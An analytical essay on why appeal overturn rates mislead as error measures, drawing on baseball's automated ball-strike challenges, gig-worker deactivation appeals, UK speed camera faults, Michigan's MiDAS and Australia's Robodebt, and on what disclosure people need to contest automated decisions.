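Three weeks into the 2026 season, players had challenged 1,050 calls, or 2.6 per cent of all ball and strike calls, according to CBS Sports' *How the ABS experiment has worked so far in the majors*. ABS reversed 54 per cent of the challenged calls, or about 1.4 per cent of all calls. MLB put umpires' accuracy at 93.5 per cent early in the season, according to Bleacher Report's *New MLB Rumors Reveal Umps 'Quietly Stewing' Over Being Held* (2026). If that rate held over those three weeks, challenges fixed fewer than a quarter of the umpires' mistakes.

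Over the full season, players made 10,557 challenges and won 5,686 of them, again 54 per cent, according to Associated Press' *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (2026). In *Challenge or Pass?*, Pipping-Gamón, Sissman and colleagues (2026) compiled 354,722 calls that were eligible for a challenge, from almost exactly the same games. On that basis, players challenged about 3.0 per cent of eligible calls and got 1.6 per cent corrected. At a 6 per cent error rate, challenges corrected just over a quarter of the mistakes.

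Before the season, FanGraphs' *Your Final Pre-Robo-Zone Umpire Accuracy Update* forecast that challenges would remove 2.1 of the 10.9 missed calls in an average game. Challenges actually removed about 2.3. Comparing 2.3 with 10.9 gives only a rough idea of the share corrected, because FanGraphs counted the 10.9 misses in 2025 against the old strike zone, while ABS overturns calls against the new one.

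Since 2025, the league has graded umpires with a buffer of three-quarters of an inch on either side of the zone's edge, according to FanGraphs' *Strike Zone Update Part 2* (2025). An umpire who calls a strike on a pitch half an inch outside can get a good mark for a call that ABS would reverse. Any accuracy figure that includes such a buffer understates how many calls players could have challenged successfully.

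Pipping-Gamón and colleagues avoid the mismatch by measuring every call against the ABS zone and weighting each mistake by its expected effect on runs. In 983 games after the mid-season break, a player who knew every pitch's exact location could have recovered 1.347 runs a game for the two teams combined. Real players recovered 0.452, about a third.

Whether a third is good depends on what the challenges are for. MLB's commissioner, Rob Manfred, told Newsday (2026) that the league never promised to get everything perfect and wanted to let players revisit a call when it mattered. That is a reasonable aim for a game, but people often describe the system as a way to correct the umpire's mistakes, which is a different aim.

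### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

Players choose to challenge calls that look wrong, so a 54 per cent overturn rate does not mean that umpires get more than half of all calls wrong.

If 6 per cent of 1,000 calls are wrong, 60 are wrong and 940 are right. At the full-season rates, players would challenge 30 of the 1,000, winning 16 and losing 14. They would therefore challenge about 27 per cent of the wrong calls and 1.5 per cent of the right ones, making a wrong call about 18 times as likely to be challenged.

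In general, let *e* be the share of decisions that are wrong, *a* the share of wrong decisions that people appeal, and *b* the share of right decisions that they appeal. If the reviewer never makes a mistake,

overturn rate = e×a / (e×a + (1−e)×b)

This has the same form as the formula for facial recognition alerts, with appeals in place of alerts. Only *e* describes the quality of the decisions. The other two quantities reflect what the people affected know, what they can afford and how much they care.

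Suppose two benefits offices each decide 1,000 claims, receive 40 appeals and allow 20, so both report an overturn rate of 50 per cent. The first office made 20 mistakes, and everyone it wronged appealed. The second made 400, but most of the people it wronged didn't know they could appeal.

A low overturn rate is just as ambiguous as a high one. It may come from good decisions, from reviewers who rarely disagree with their colleagues, or from an appeal process so easy that people file even when they are unlikely to win.

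The number of overturned decisions sets a minimum for the number of errors. If baseball's automated ball-strike system (ABS) was right each time it overturned a call, umpires got at least 1.6 per cent of calls wrong. Finding the other errors means checking decisions that nobody appealed, ideally a random sample. Baseball's cameras do this almost for free, but a benefits office would have to pay someone to decide old cases again.

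Selection also explains why the overturn rate varies so much within one season. Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis* (2026) breaks down 4,452 challenges from the first months of 2026.

| Situation | Challenges | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|
| First inning, two challenges left | 407 | 60% |
| Ninth inning, two challenges left | 300 | 36% |
| First pitch to a batter | 967 | 59% |
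| Three balls and two strikes | 410 | 38% |
| Bases empty | 2,310 | 55% |
| Bases loaded | 189 | 41% |

With three balls and two strikes, the next call ends the batter's turn, so a challenge is worth making even if it will probably fail. By the ninth inning, usually the last, a team has little reason to save a challenge. Umpires may also concentrate harder at tense moments, which would lower the overturn rate too, but they are unlikely to improve enough between the first inning and the ninth to account for a fall from 60 to 36 per cent.

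A team can even do better by losing more challenges. Pipping-Gamón and colleagues set out the choice in terms of *G*, the runs a team can expect to gain from a reversal, and *L*, the runs it can expect to lose later by having one challenge fewer. A challenge is worth making when the chance of winning it exceeds

L / (G + L)

They give two first-inning examples. Starling Marte of Kansas City took a called third strike that ended the inning with two runners on base. The public tracking data put the pitch outside the zone, but he didn't challenge. A reversal would have gained his team 0.782 runs and a failed challenge would have lost it 0.090, so he needed only a 10 per cent chance of being right. Nathaniel Lowe of Cincinnati challenged the first pitch he saw, with the bases empty, and won. The reversal gained his team 0.032 runs, but a failed challenge would have lost it 0.085, so he should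 have been 73 per cent sure. Lowe's challenge raised the league's overturn rate, but that rate doesn't include Marte's decision not to challenge.

A policy based on this rule, when applied to the 983 games, made 6.14 challenges a game, compared with the players' 4.59. It won 43.8 per cent of them, compared with the players' 54.7 per cent, but recovered 18.5 per cent more runs. The estimate depends on a model of how well players see the ball, and it assumes that each game would otherwise have unfolded in the same way. Neither assumption affects the point that a success rate does not count the good challenges a team never made.

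J.T. Realmuto, Philadelphia's catcher, won all six of his challenges in the first three weeks, and CBS Sports said he wasn't challenging enough. He finished with an 81 per cent success rate, the best of any catcher with at least 75 challenges. William Contreras of Milwaukee won only 57 per cent but challenged 185 times, and by the league's estimate he saved more runs than any other catcher.

### Who wins challenges

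Over the season, catchers won 59 per cent of their challenges, batters 49 per cent and pitchers 40 per cent. The usual explanation is that some players see the pitch better than others. A catcher crouches directly behind the plate, while a pitcher finishes his throw more than 50 feet away and is often still moving when the ball arrives. Pitchers seem to know their view is worse, since they made only 92 of the 4,452 challenges that Baseball Reference counted. Batters have a decent view but sometimes challenge out of frustration.

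The comparison isn't entirely fair to batters. They can challenge only called strikes, and the fielding side can challenge only called balls, so part of the gap may come from the kinds of mistakes umpires make. Batters may also be getting better at challenging. They won more often in the playoffs than in the regular season, even though teams challenged more overall, according to the Associated Press's *Hitters are winning more challenges in postseason, teams are challenging more overall* (2026).

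An evaluator learns more from who fails to appeal. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*, looked at ball-strike calls that were wrong by one to three inches when the wronged side still had a challenge left. Batters challenged roughly 19 to 30 per cent of the wrong calls against them, depending on how far off the call was, and the fielding side challenged 31 to 65 per cent. Players' choices followed what they could see at the time much more closely than where the ball went.

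So professionals with a close view and an almost instant appeal leave many clear mistakes unchallenged. Lee and colleagues warn that an unchallenged call doesn't necessarily mean the player accepted it, because the player may have missed the error or been saving the challenge. Similarly, a driver who pays a fine without complaint doesn't necessarily accept that it was correct.

### How wrong a decision must be

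ABS decides each challenge without considering the umpire's call. If the cameras show the ball a tenth of an inch outside the zone, the pitch is a ball. Baseball uses a stricter test when a team disputes whether a runner was safe. The video officials then need clear and convincing evidence to change the umpire's call.

Football's video assistant referee (VAR), an official who watches recordings of the match, works under a similar restriction. The VAR can advise the referee on a few kinds of decision, chiefly goals, penalties and red cards. Under the protocol in the Laws of the Game, the VAR should step in only for a "clear and obvious error" or a serious incident that the referee missed. That threshold doesn't apply to whether a player was in an offside position, which is a question of fact. The VAR checks every incident of these kinds without being asked, so football avoids baseball's problem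 of mistakes that nobody challenges.

The standard of review affects both the overturn rate and the number of mistakes left standing. In an invented example, a reviewer examines 100 decisions. In 60 of them the reviewer sees a 10 per cent chance that the referee was wrong, in 25 a 60 per cent chance, and in 15 a 95 per cent chance. On average, about 35 of the 100 are wrong.

A reviewer who decides afresh reverses the last two groups, which gives an overturn rate of 40 per cent. About 17 mistakes remain, including some the reviewer introduced. A reviewer who reverses only clear errors overturns just the 15 near-certain cases, so the overturn rate drops to 15 per cent and about 22 mistakes remain. The refereeing was identical in both cases, but anyone comparing the two overturn rates would conclude that the second referee was much better.

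A panel in England's Premier League judges the referee and the video assistant referee (VAR) separately after each round of matches. It sometimes finds that the referee was wrong but the VAR was right not to intervene, because the error was not clear enough. In February 2025 the league said that VARs had made 13 errors so far that season, nine by failing to intervene and four by intervening when they shouldn't have. That total excludes referees' mistakes that were not clear enough for the VAR to intervene.

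The argument for deferring to a football referee is that many decisions apply a standard on which competent people can disagree, such as whether a tackle was reckless. The referee also saw the tackle at full speed from a few yards away, while slow motion may make an ordinary one look vicious. This argument works only where the first decision-maker had some advantage over the reviewer. If an app closes an account because its average rating fell below 4.6, without collecting statements from anyone, the reviewer has no reason to defer. Asking only whether the closure was clearly wrong will then leave mistakes uncorrected.

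### Appeals against account closures

App companies call closing a worker's account "deactivation". It takes effect immediately, so the penalty is already in force when a worker appeals.

In *Fired by an App* (2023), the Asian Law Caucus and Rideshare Drivers United surveyed 810 drivers in California. Two-thirds said a company had deactivated them, at least temporarily, and about three in ten of those said they got no explanation. Rideshare Drivers United campaigns for drivers, so the survey may have attracted people with a grievance. In *The Gig Trap* (2025), Human Rights Watch surveyed 127 platform workers in Texas and reported that companies later cleared nearly half of those they had deactivated. That figure covers all deactivated respondents, whether or not they appealed, so it is closer to an error rate than an overturn rate would be, but the sample is small.

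Seattle offers better evidence on what happens when drivers get help. In 2021 the city gave ride-hailing drivers the right to challenge a deactivation before a neutral arbitrator, with representation from a centre run by the Drivers Union. The labour researcher Andrew Wolf analysed 1,420 cases for *Deactivation With and Without Representation* and found that about 80 per cent of represented drivers got their accounts back.

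Drivers in Seattle who had done something serious had less reason to ask for help, and a company may reinstate someone as a compromise, so the 80 per cent success rate does not show that 80 per cent of deactivations were wrong. But the rate is very close to Realmuto's, and a rate that high suggests that people appealed too rarely and that other drivers with good cases probably never tried. It also suggests that the companies' own procedures missed many mistakes.

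Washington State took over the regulation of ride-hailing in 2022 with a statewide law that requires companies to agree an appeals procedure with a driver resource centre, which represents the driver. The company has up to 30 days to explain its decision and hand over the information behind it. The two sides then have another 30 days to settle the matter informally before a neutral third party applies a just-cause standard.

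Two months is quick by the standards of litigation, but a driver who earns $200 a day, five days a week, would lose about $8,600 in that time without the app. Whether the company must make up that loss may therefore matter more to the driver than the exact standard of review.

Since January 2025, Seattle has normally required companies that offer food delivery and other app work to give workers 14 days' notice before deactivating them. Workers can then challenge the decision for up to 90 days and should get an answer within 14 days. Companies can deactivate a worker immediately for egregious misconduct. That exception is hard to object to, since few passengers would want a driver accused of assault to keep working for two weeks, but it means that mistakes in the most serious cases take effect immediately. Uber and Instacart sued to stop the law, and a federal judge refused to block it in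 December 2024.

The European Union's Platform Work Directive requires platforms to give workers a written statement of reasons no later than the day a restriction takes effect, and to answer a request for review within two weeks. Member states had to write the directive into national law by 2 December 2026. Earlier, drivers had gone to court in the Netherlands to get reasons from Uber.

### Why most drivers pay

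A driver in England who receives a penalty from a council's camera can challenge it with the council and then appeal to an independent tribunal for free, without having to pay the penalty in the meantime. But drivers take fewer than one penalty in a hundred to the tribunals. They win roughly half of those cases, some of them because the council doesn't defend the fine.

The discount for paying early explains much of this. A £160 fine in London falls to £80 if the driver pays within 14 days, and a driver who loses at the tribunal pays the full amount. Suppose the appeal would take up time that the driver values at £40. If *p* is the chance of winning, the expected cost of appealing is

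£160 × (1 − p) + £40

This is less than £80 only if *p* is above 75 per cent. A driver who is 70 per cent sure that the fine is wrong would lose less on average by paying it. If everyone made this calculation correctly, the tribunals would allow more than three-quarters of appeals. They allow fewer, presumably because some people overestimate their chances and others appeal on principle.

Offering a discount saves councils the expense of chasing payment and lets guilty drivers pay less. But it also makes the appeal rate almost worthless as evidence of accuracy, because a council could halve the number of appeals just by raising the discount. Speeding drivers have even less reason to contest a doubtful reading, because they risk a much larger fine if they go to court.

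Unlike motorists, deactivated drivers have no discount to accept and may have a whole income to recover. Many more of them would be willing to appeal, but they often lack the notice, evidence or independent tribunal that motorists have but rarely use.

### Appeals as a way of finding errors

In *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (1995), the economist Steven Shavell asked why a legal system should have appeals when it could spend the money on making better initial decisions. His answer was that appeals can use information that the parties have and the system lacks. If people can usually tell when a decision about them is wrong, and a reviewer is more likely to reverse a wrong decision than a right one, then people with bad cases will mostly not appeal. The state can then concentrate its effort on a small group of decisions in which mistakes are common.

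Appeals separate wrong decisions from right ones only if the cost of appealing falls within a certain range. Suppose a reviewer reverses 80 per cent of the wrong decisions that people appeal and 10 per cent of the right ones. A worker with £2,000 at stake expects to gain £1,600 from appealing a wrong decision and £200 from appealing a right one. If appealing costs between £200 and £1,600, wronged workers will appeal and the others will not. With a £100 fine, the range is £10 to £80. An afternoon off work costs many drivers more than £80, so they pay the fine even when it is wrong. Shavell proposes that the state charge a fee where appealing is too cheap and subsidise it where it is too expensive.

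In baseball, the risk of losing a challenge discourages weak appeals, as a fee would. It sorts cases imperfectly, since players still fail in nearly half their challenges because they can't be sure where the ball went. Shavell's argument depends on how well appellants can judge whether a decision was wrong. A worker who receives a message about an unspecified "violation of terms" may not know whether the company has made a mistake, so explaining decisions properly would be fairer and would also improve the sorting. A fee also sorts people by wealth, because someone who has just lost an income may be unable to afford £200 for an appeal that is very likely to succeed.

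The US Supreme Court made a similar calculation in a 1976 constitutional case, *Mathews v. Eldridge*. A federal agency had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits without a hearing. The Court decided that a hearing afterwards, with back payment if he won, was enough, even though claimants typically waited more than a year for the final decision.

The parties argued about overturn rates, which, as in baseball, depended on which decisions were counted. The reversal rate was 58.6 per cent among people who had kept appealing after the agency reconsidered their case, but 3.3 per cent for decisions overall. Claimants could also add medical evidence throughout the process, so a reversal didn't necessarily mean that the first official had misjudged the file. The Court remarked that "bare statistics rarely provide a satisfactory measure" of whether a procedure is fair.

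Its own test weighs the individual's interest and the errors that extra safeguards would prevent against the public cost. The test binds only government, so an app company can ignore it, but anyone designing an appeal can use the arithmetic. Suppose a licensing agency automatically suspends 1,000 taxi drivers a year. Fifty of the suspensions are wrong, each wrongful suspension costs the driver £3,000, and a hearing costs the agency £60.

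Suppose the agency gives every driver a hearing before suspension, at a cost of £60,000, and the hearings catch 30 of the 50 mistakes. That saves drivers £90,000, a net gain of £30,000. Now suppose it holds hearings only on request. A hundred drivers ask, of whom 30 are in the right, and the hearings catch 18 of these mistakes. That saves drivers £54,000 and costs £6,000, a net gain of £48,000. On these figures the agency should hold hearings only on request, even though 32 drivers are wrongly suspended instead of 20. Most of the additional 12 never asked for a hearing.

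If the penalty were a £100 fine, hearings would fail the test under either plan. Even if the agency held hearings only on request, it would spend £6,000 to save drivers £1,800.

The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw objected to this way of thinking in *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication in Mathews v. Eldridge*, published in the year of the judgment. He argued that the Court had treated a hearing as a way to reduce errors and had ignored what it means to the person who gets one. In his view, officials who decide someone's case without letting that person speak fail to respect their dignity, even if they decide correctly. On this view, a driver who loses after explaining herself to an adjudicator has been treated with more respect than a driver who gets a form letter.

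One could include dignity in the calculation as part of the private interest, but nobody knows what value to give it, and an agency under pressure to save money will tend to choose a low one. Unlimited hearings would not solve the problem either, because their cost comes out of the same budget as the benefits. A short conversation with someone who has the power to cancel the fine would address much of Mashaw's concern and cost far less than £60 a case.

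Citron's objection to the *Mathews* test also applies to this arithmetic. This calculation values a hearing at only the £100 that one driver might recover, even if that driver proves that the camera was applying the wrong limit to everyone it caught that month.

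## Errors that repeat across many cases

A driver who proves that a camera applied the wrong speed limit gets her own fine cancelled. The other drivers it caught that month have already paid, and they will get nothing back unless somebody searches the records for them.

A systemic error is a fault that produces the same wrong decision in many cases. Correcting one case means reversing the decision and compensating the person for their loss, but correcting the system requires removing the fault, then finding and repaying everyone else it affected, including people who never complained.

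An average error rate does not show whether mistakes share a cause. Two hypothetical benefits offices each decide 1,000 claims a month and get 5 per cent wrong on average. In one office, clerks make unrelated mistakes, so about 50 people a month get a wrong decision, and the number seldom rises above 65. The other office uses software that makes no mistakes in nineteen months out of twenty and wrongly refuses every claim in the twentieth. In that month 1,000 people have no money for rent, and they all appeal to a tribunal that normally hears a few dozen cases.

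Most real faults affect only people in some situation that nobody tested. On England's motorways, the situation was a speed limit that had just changed.

### Signs and cameras out of step

On busy stretches of motorway, electronic signs lower the speed limit when traffic builds up and raise it again afterwards. HADECS3X cameras enforce the displayed limit, so each camera needs data on the sign's current limit and when it took effect. Drivers should get about ten seconds' grace after a change, according to Irwin Mitchell.

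National Highways, the state-owned company that runs these roads, began upgrading the cameras in 2019. After that, signs and cameras sometimes changed at different times, around ten seconds apart according to GB News' *Labour moves to correct a major speed camera error*. If the limit rises from 40 to 50 mph, a driver may speed up to 50, as the sign allows, and pass a camera that is still enforcing 40. Police normally act from 46 mph in a 40 zone, so the driver gets a letter.

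Avon and Somerset Police's *Speed camera certificates* lists calibration certificates for the HADECS3X cameras on the M4 and M5, but these cover only the speed reading, which is correct in this example. In *Speed enforcement on the Strategic Road Network*, the transport minister Simon Lightwood told Parliament in December 2025 that the fault could also catch drivers before they had time to slow down for a lower limit.

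Lightwood put the number of wrong activations since 2021 at about 2,650, or 0.04 per cent of roughly 6 million, and not every activation led to a penalty. The Department for Transport's *Independent review on the National Highways (NH) speeding enforcement issue* (2026) counted 154 affected cameras on a tenth of the country's motorways and major A-roads. On average, each of these cameras activated wrongly about once every three months. They stood in 22 police force areas, so a typical force would have had two or three wrong activations a month among more than 5,000, and was unlikely to notice a pattern.

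A fault in fewer cameras can do as much damage. Cunningham (2026), in *C&AG*, reported that defects in two fixed cameras in Ireland invalidated more than 2,700 speeding offences. That is an average of about 1,350 per camera, compared with 17 in England. Such a concentrated fault should be easier to spot.

### From one challenge to a national fault

Ames (2026), citing a later independent review in *Cover-up, spin and defensiveness do not breed confidence*, reports that National Highways first learned of a problem in January 2025. On 10 September, after a challenge to a speeding offence, it told the Department for Transport of an anomaly on the M5 and said it was checking other sites. By 13 October it had established that the fault was national. On 17 October it told its supplier to stop sending data from the variable limits to the police. At just under two wrong activations a day, the cameras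 probably wrongly recorded about 500 more drivers between January and that instruction.

An appeal exposed the fault, but most drivers had little reason to bring one. PHTM, a magazine for taxi drivers, quotes a man who paid for a speed awareness course because he thought a challenge would be hard to win. He may well have been right, since his evidence would have been his memory of a sign, and English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary.

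The public did not learn of the fault until mid-December. Lightwood said ministers had wanted to have an approved fix first, to avoid undermining confidence in enforcement or changing how people drove. Motorists who know that cameras are off may speed, and newspapers would soon have heard about letters to hundreds of wrongly accused drivers. But anyone who had lost a licence because of the fault had to wait two more months to find out.

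The National Police Chiefs' Council told the affected forces to cancel cases in progress, whether or not the fault was involved. Forces cancelled tens of thousands of courses and dropped thousands of fixed penalties and prosecutions. If the average error rate applied to these cases, about nine in every 20,000 cancelled courses would have been offered in error.

The fix took much longer than the first announcement suggested. National Highways published *Fix being rolled out after variable speed camera anomaly* in December 2025. The following month, Lightwood (2026) said in *Speed Limits* that work to put the fix in place was continuing "as a priority". In October the roads minister, Justin Madders, said it was still being tested, in an answer quoted in *Speed camera go-slow continues* (Ames, 2026).

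*154 speed cameras deactivated after drivers are wrongly fined* (Jervis, 2026) reports that the Home Office withdrew the cameras' type approval in November 2026, which in effect made them unusable for catching speeding drivers. Testing had found another possible fault from the same upgrade. National Highways said it was ending its arrangement with the supplier, Verra Mobility, to use the cameras for enforcement.

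The government published the independent review, by Tracey Westall, on the same day. According to Ames, Westall identified ten missed opportunities to control the problem between the first report and the December announcement. She found that National Highways had made limited use of data, wrongly assumed it knew the cause and scale, and failed to follow its own crisis procedures. She also wrote of "voices not heard". Ames is a hostile critic of the company, but the passages he quotes are damning in themselves.

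Westall was a non-executive director of the department that oversees National Highways, which calls for some caution about the review's independence. The review's terms also barred her from determining liability or apportioning blame, so she could recommend better procedures but not decide who should have tested the link between cameras and signs.

### How a 0.04 per cent error rate discredited the cameras

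Most public offices would welcome an error rate of 0.04 per cent, and a camera that accurate would seem to put a driver's guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

The average error rate was the wrong figure for a driver who said the sign had just changed, because the errors happened only around changes in the limit. If one activation in 500 happened then, that would be 12,000 activations, and the 2,650 errors would make 22 per cent of them wrong. There would be considerable doubt about those drivers' cases, even though the cameras were almost perfect for everybody else.

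The figure also covers only the kind of error that National Highways knew to look for, so it leaves out the possible further fault that testers found later and speeding drivers whom the cameras missed. AutoSpies' *UK Dismantles Errant Speed Cameras After Issuing Over 2,600 Bogus Tickets* (2026), which reproduces part of Jervis's article, describes a programmed delay of 17.33 seconds between signs and cameras that may have let people speed unpunished soon after a limit dropped. Because the checks missed one fault for about five years, they were poor evidence that there were no others.

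Because of type approval, doubt about some readings then became a reason to discard them all. Under the Road Traffic Offenders Act 1988, a court can accept a speed camera's record as evidence only if the government has approved that type of device. The approval covers the whole model, so withdrawing it makes the correct readings inadmissible along with the wrong ones.

National Highways developed a "data check" to prevent further wrong prosecutions, according to What Car?'s *Thousands of drivers wrongly fined for speeding due to faulty speed cameras*. A simple version would have discarded any camera activation within half a minute of a change in the speed limit and kept the rest. Such a filter might have worked if the original fault had been the only one, but it would not protect against a different fault.

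Madders said ministers would not accept even a "hypothetical risk" of incorrect prosecutions. No method of enforcement, including a police officer with a speed gun, could meet that standard. The decision also means that breaches are missed on roads where drivers need to obey the signs, including the red crosses that close a lane. A better justification would be that nobody could yet say how large the remaining risk was.

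The fault also showed that a sign and a camera can each pass their own tests while the connection between them is faulty. Lord Hendy, another transport minister, told the House of Lords in January 2026 that the problem came from "the interaction of two systems" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Two months earlier, Jones (2025) had confirmed in *Roads* that the Home Office was already reviewing its standard for approving such equipment.

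### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Unlike the motorway cameras, which were nearly always right, Michigan's system for detecting unemployment fraud was nearly always wrong. From its launch in October 2013 until August 2015, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) could flag a claimant for suspected fraud and bill them without any official looking at the case.

MiDAS compared what claimants had told the state with what employers had reported. Employers reported wages by quarter, but eligibility for benefits depended on weekly earnings, so the software could spread a quarter's wages evenly over its 13 weeks. Suppose a worker earns $6,500 in six weeks, loses the job and claims benefits for the other seven. Averaged over the quarter, those wages come to $500 a week, so the worker appears to have concealed $500 of earnings in every week of the claim.

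A mismatch triggered a multiple-choice questionnaire about whether the claimant had deliberately given false information and why they had expected to be entitled to benefit. Anyone who chose an answer that the program treated as an admission received a finding of fraud. So did anyone who failed to reply within ten days, because MiDAS treated silence as evidence of the intent that fraud requires.

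People often had an innocent reason for not responding. The claimants in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, which a federal appeals court considered in 2019, alleged that the agency put questionnaires in online accounts that people had stopped checking when their benefits ended. They also said that the notices did not properly explain the accusation. Some people first heard of it when the state took their tax refund or part of their wages.

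The penalty was up to four times the supposed overpayment, on top of the overpayment. If the worker in the example had received $300 a week, the bill would have been $2,100 plus a penalty of up to $8,400, before interest.

The 93 per cent error rate that Ho and colleagues cite comes from the state's first review, which covered 22,427 automated findings and rejected 20,965 of them. Robert Charette, in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (2018), reported a fuller review, which found that 85 per cent of 40,195 fully automated findings, or about 34,000, were wrong. In another 22,589 cases an official had played some part, and 44 per cent of those findings were wrong. The error rate in the cases involving officials suggests that the trouble lay partly in the information and procedures that people and software shared.

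By August 2017 the state had refunded about $21 million, but compensation for the harm took much longer. Grant Bauserman, whose money the agency had taken, brought a class action in 2015. The state argued that the claims were too late because the time limit ran from its original notices. In 2019 Michigan's Supreme Court decided that the limit ran from when the agency took the money, an important difference for people who had never seen a notice. In 2022 the court ruled that claimants could seek damages for a breach of their constitutional right to due process.

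The state then agreed to pay $20 million, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024, more than eight years after Bauserman sued. About 3,000 people shared the money. The settlement covered only people from whom the agency had taken money, so it excluded someone who had spent two years fighting a false fraud accusation but had not paid anything.

Australia's Robodebt scheme used a similar average on a far larger scale. The welfare agency took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it by 26 and treated the result as their income in every fortnight. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and claimed benefit in the second half seemed to have earned A$1,000 a fortnight while on benefit. The agency then expected that person to disprove the resulting debt, often with payslips that were years old. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard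 welfare appeals, ruled that an average could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, but it went on averaging other people's income until November 2019, when it conceded a test case in the Federal Court. By then it had unlawfully claimed about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people.

### Measuring detection and repair

Evaluators can also measure how an authority responds to errors, which accuracy figures leave out. One useful measure is the time from the first complaint to when the authority recognises a common fault. For the motorway cameras, this was about nine months, from January 2025 to the finding that the fault was national. In Australia, 32 months passed between Carney's first ruling and the end of averaging. The count should start from the first complaint, because an authority that counts from when senior managers accept the problem can make even a very slow response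 look quick.

Time matters because a fault goes on producing errors at some rate until somebody stops it:

people wrongly affected = errors per day × days until the fault stops

For a given fault, halving the delay halves the harm. That includes the silent period before anyone complains, which routine audits can shorten if auditors choose the right cases. If *p* is the share of cases that are wrong, the chance that a random sample of *n* cases contains at least one of them is

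1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

At the motorway cameras' average error rate, auditors would have needed to check about 6,800 activations against the signs' records to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one mistake. If 22 per cent of activations just after a limit change were wrong, as in the earlier illustration, checking 13 of those would have been enough. Auditors should therefore do much of their checking just after a change, such as a new limit or a software update.

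An evaluator should also ask what share of affected people the authority found without an appeal. In *National Highways variable speed camera anomaly*, the British government told drivers to do nothing and wait for the police to contact them. This spares drivers from having to prove a fault they could not have known about, but it works only if the search is complete. National Highways first counted errors from 2021, although the upgrade began in 2019, and was still searching the earlier records when the review began. Relying on appeals alone leaves far more errors uncorrected. In baseball, where players can challenge a call within seconds, challenges corrected only about a quarter of umpires' mistakes.

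A remedy may also restore only part of each person's loss. Drivers could get their fines back and the points removed from their licences, but points can also raise insurance premiums. Someone who paid a £100 fine and £300 in extra premiums recovers a quarter of the loss if the police refund only the fine. Lord Young of Cookham asked in the Lords about people who had lost their licences and then their jobs. Lord Hendy replied that drivers could contact National Highways with evidence of such costs.

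Lord Burnett of Maldon, a former Lord Chief Justice, pointed out that insurers often do not explain why a premium has risen. Lord Hendy suggested comparing one year's premium with another's, though premiums change for many other reasons. The watchdog Transport Focus (2025) asked for redress that was "simple to claim and fair". A fixed payment for each year that wrongful points stayed on a licence would be simpler than requiring drivers to prove their losses, though it would slightly overpay some of them.

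An evaluation should also count correct findings that an authority has to abandon. Police cancelled far more cases than the fault could have affected, and some of the drivers in the cancelled cases had been speeding dangerously. Better records of which speed limit was displayed, and when, might have let the police keep those cases.

### Are machine errors easier to undo?

Supporters of automation can argue from these cases that a machine's mistakes are easier to correct than people's, which are scattered and leave few traces. Because a machine repeats the same mistake and keeps a log, whoever discovers it once can find and reverse every instance. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein similarly argued that investigators can examine an algorithm for bias by changing one fact about an applicant and running it again,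 which they cannot do with a manager's memory of a decision.

There is a strong argument that an automated system's errors are easier to repair than those of individual officers. National Highways identified about 2,650 wrong activations among 6 million. Nobody could produce a similar list of the Florida drivers who paid a full speeding fine because an officer was more lenient with white drivers. A software fix also takes effect everywhere, while retraining several thousand officers may change very little.

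It is less convincing about detection. When one caseworker refuses claims that colleagues would allow, a supervisor can notice the inconsistency. Software that refuses everyone in the same position looks consistent, and a claimant who asks around will find that others got the same answer. The motorway fault was discovered only after someone disputed a result, although the company had the data to find it.

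Logs also have to contain the facts needed to identify wrong decisions. The motorway search was possible because a record of when a sign changed can show whether a camera was enforcing the correct limit. MiDAS could record that a claimant had not answered a questionnaire, but that record did not show whether she had seen it or meant to deceive anyone. The state had to review such cases one at a time, as it would have if a careless official had decided them.

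An authority that claims this advantage could prove it before anything goes wrong. Food companies rehearse product recalls by choosing a batch and timing how long their staff take to trace it. A police force could do the same by pretending that the clock on one sign had run ten seconds slow since the spring. It could then publish how long it took to list the affected drivers and how many it could not find.

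## What must be disclosed, and to whom

A driver who thought a motorway camera was not synchronised with its sign could not have proved it alone, because National Highways held the records of what the sign had displayed. Whether an outsider can find such a fault depends on what the authority discloses and to whom.

| What the authority discloses | Who can use it | What they can do with it |
|---|---|---|
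| The fact that it used a system | The person affected, the public | Ask for the other items |
| The rule as coded, with its thresholds | Lawyers, auditors, campaign groups | Compare it with the written rule |
| The evidence in the individual case | The person affected and their lawyer | Show that a fact is wrong or missing |
| The reasons for the decision | The person affected | Decide whether to appeal, and on what ground |
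| Tested error rates | Defence counsel, courts, auditors, journalists | Judge how much weight a result deserves |
| Source code and logs | Experts working for a defendant or an auditor | Find a fault and trace the cases it affected |

Disclosure achieves little unless the recipient can use what is disclosed. A patient in Colorado could not have used the benefits source code, but a welfare lawyer with a plain list of the system's income limits could probably have found the illegal ones in an afternoon.

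People who don't know that software played a part in their case have no reason to ask how it worked. In 2015 undercover officers in Jacksonville, Florida, bought cocaine from a man and photographed him. Facial recognition software led the police to Willie Lynch, who said they had the wrong man. He learned about the software only shortly before his trial, and asked for photographs of the other people the software had suggested. A Florida appeals court refused in 2018 because Lynch could not show that those people resembled him, which he could hardly have done without seeing the photographs. But in *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors to hand over details of a similar search, including the software's error rates.

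### Explanation without evidence

Even a truthful explanation may not help someone prove that a decision is wrong. Suppose a bank refuses a loan because of the applicant's high debts, but has counted another person's debt as hers. The letter tells her that her debts were too high, but she needs the list of debts to show the mistake. Baseball crowds see an animation of each challenged pitch, but a batter could not use it to prove that the cameras had misplaced the ball.

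Stewart (2026) argues in *Beyond Explanation* that regulators have concentrated on explaining decisions and neglected the evidence people need to contest them. American credit law, for example, requires a lender to name the main factors behind a refusal, but it does not let the applicant check the calculation or find out whether correcting a disputed debt would change the result.

Stewart compiled 168 legal disputes over algorithms from 2012 to 2025, of which 120 had finished. Claimants who obtained at least some evidence about the system won 101 of 109 cases, while those who obtained none won 1 of 11. The four claimants who had detailed explanations but no evidence all lost.

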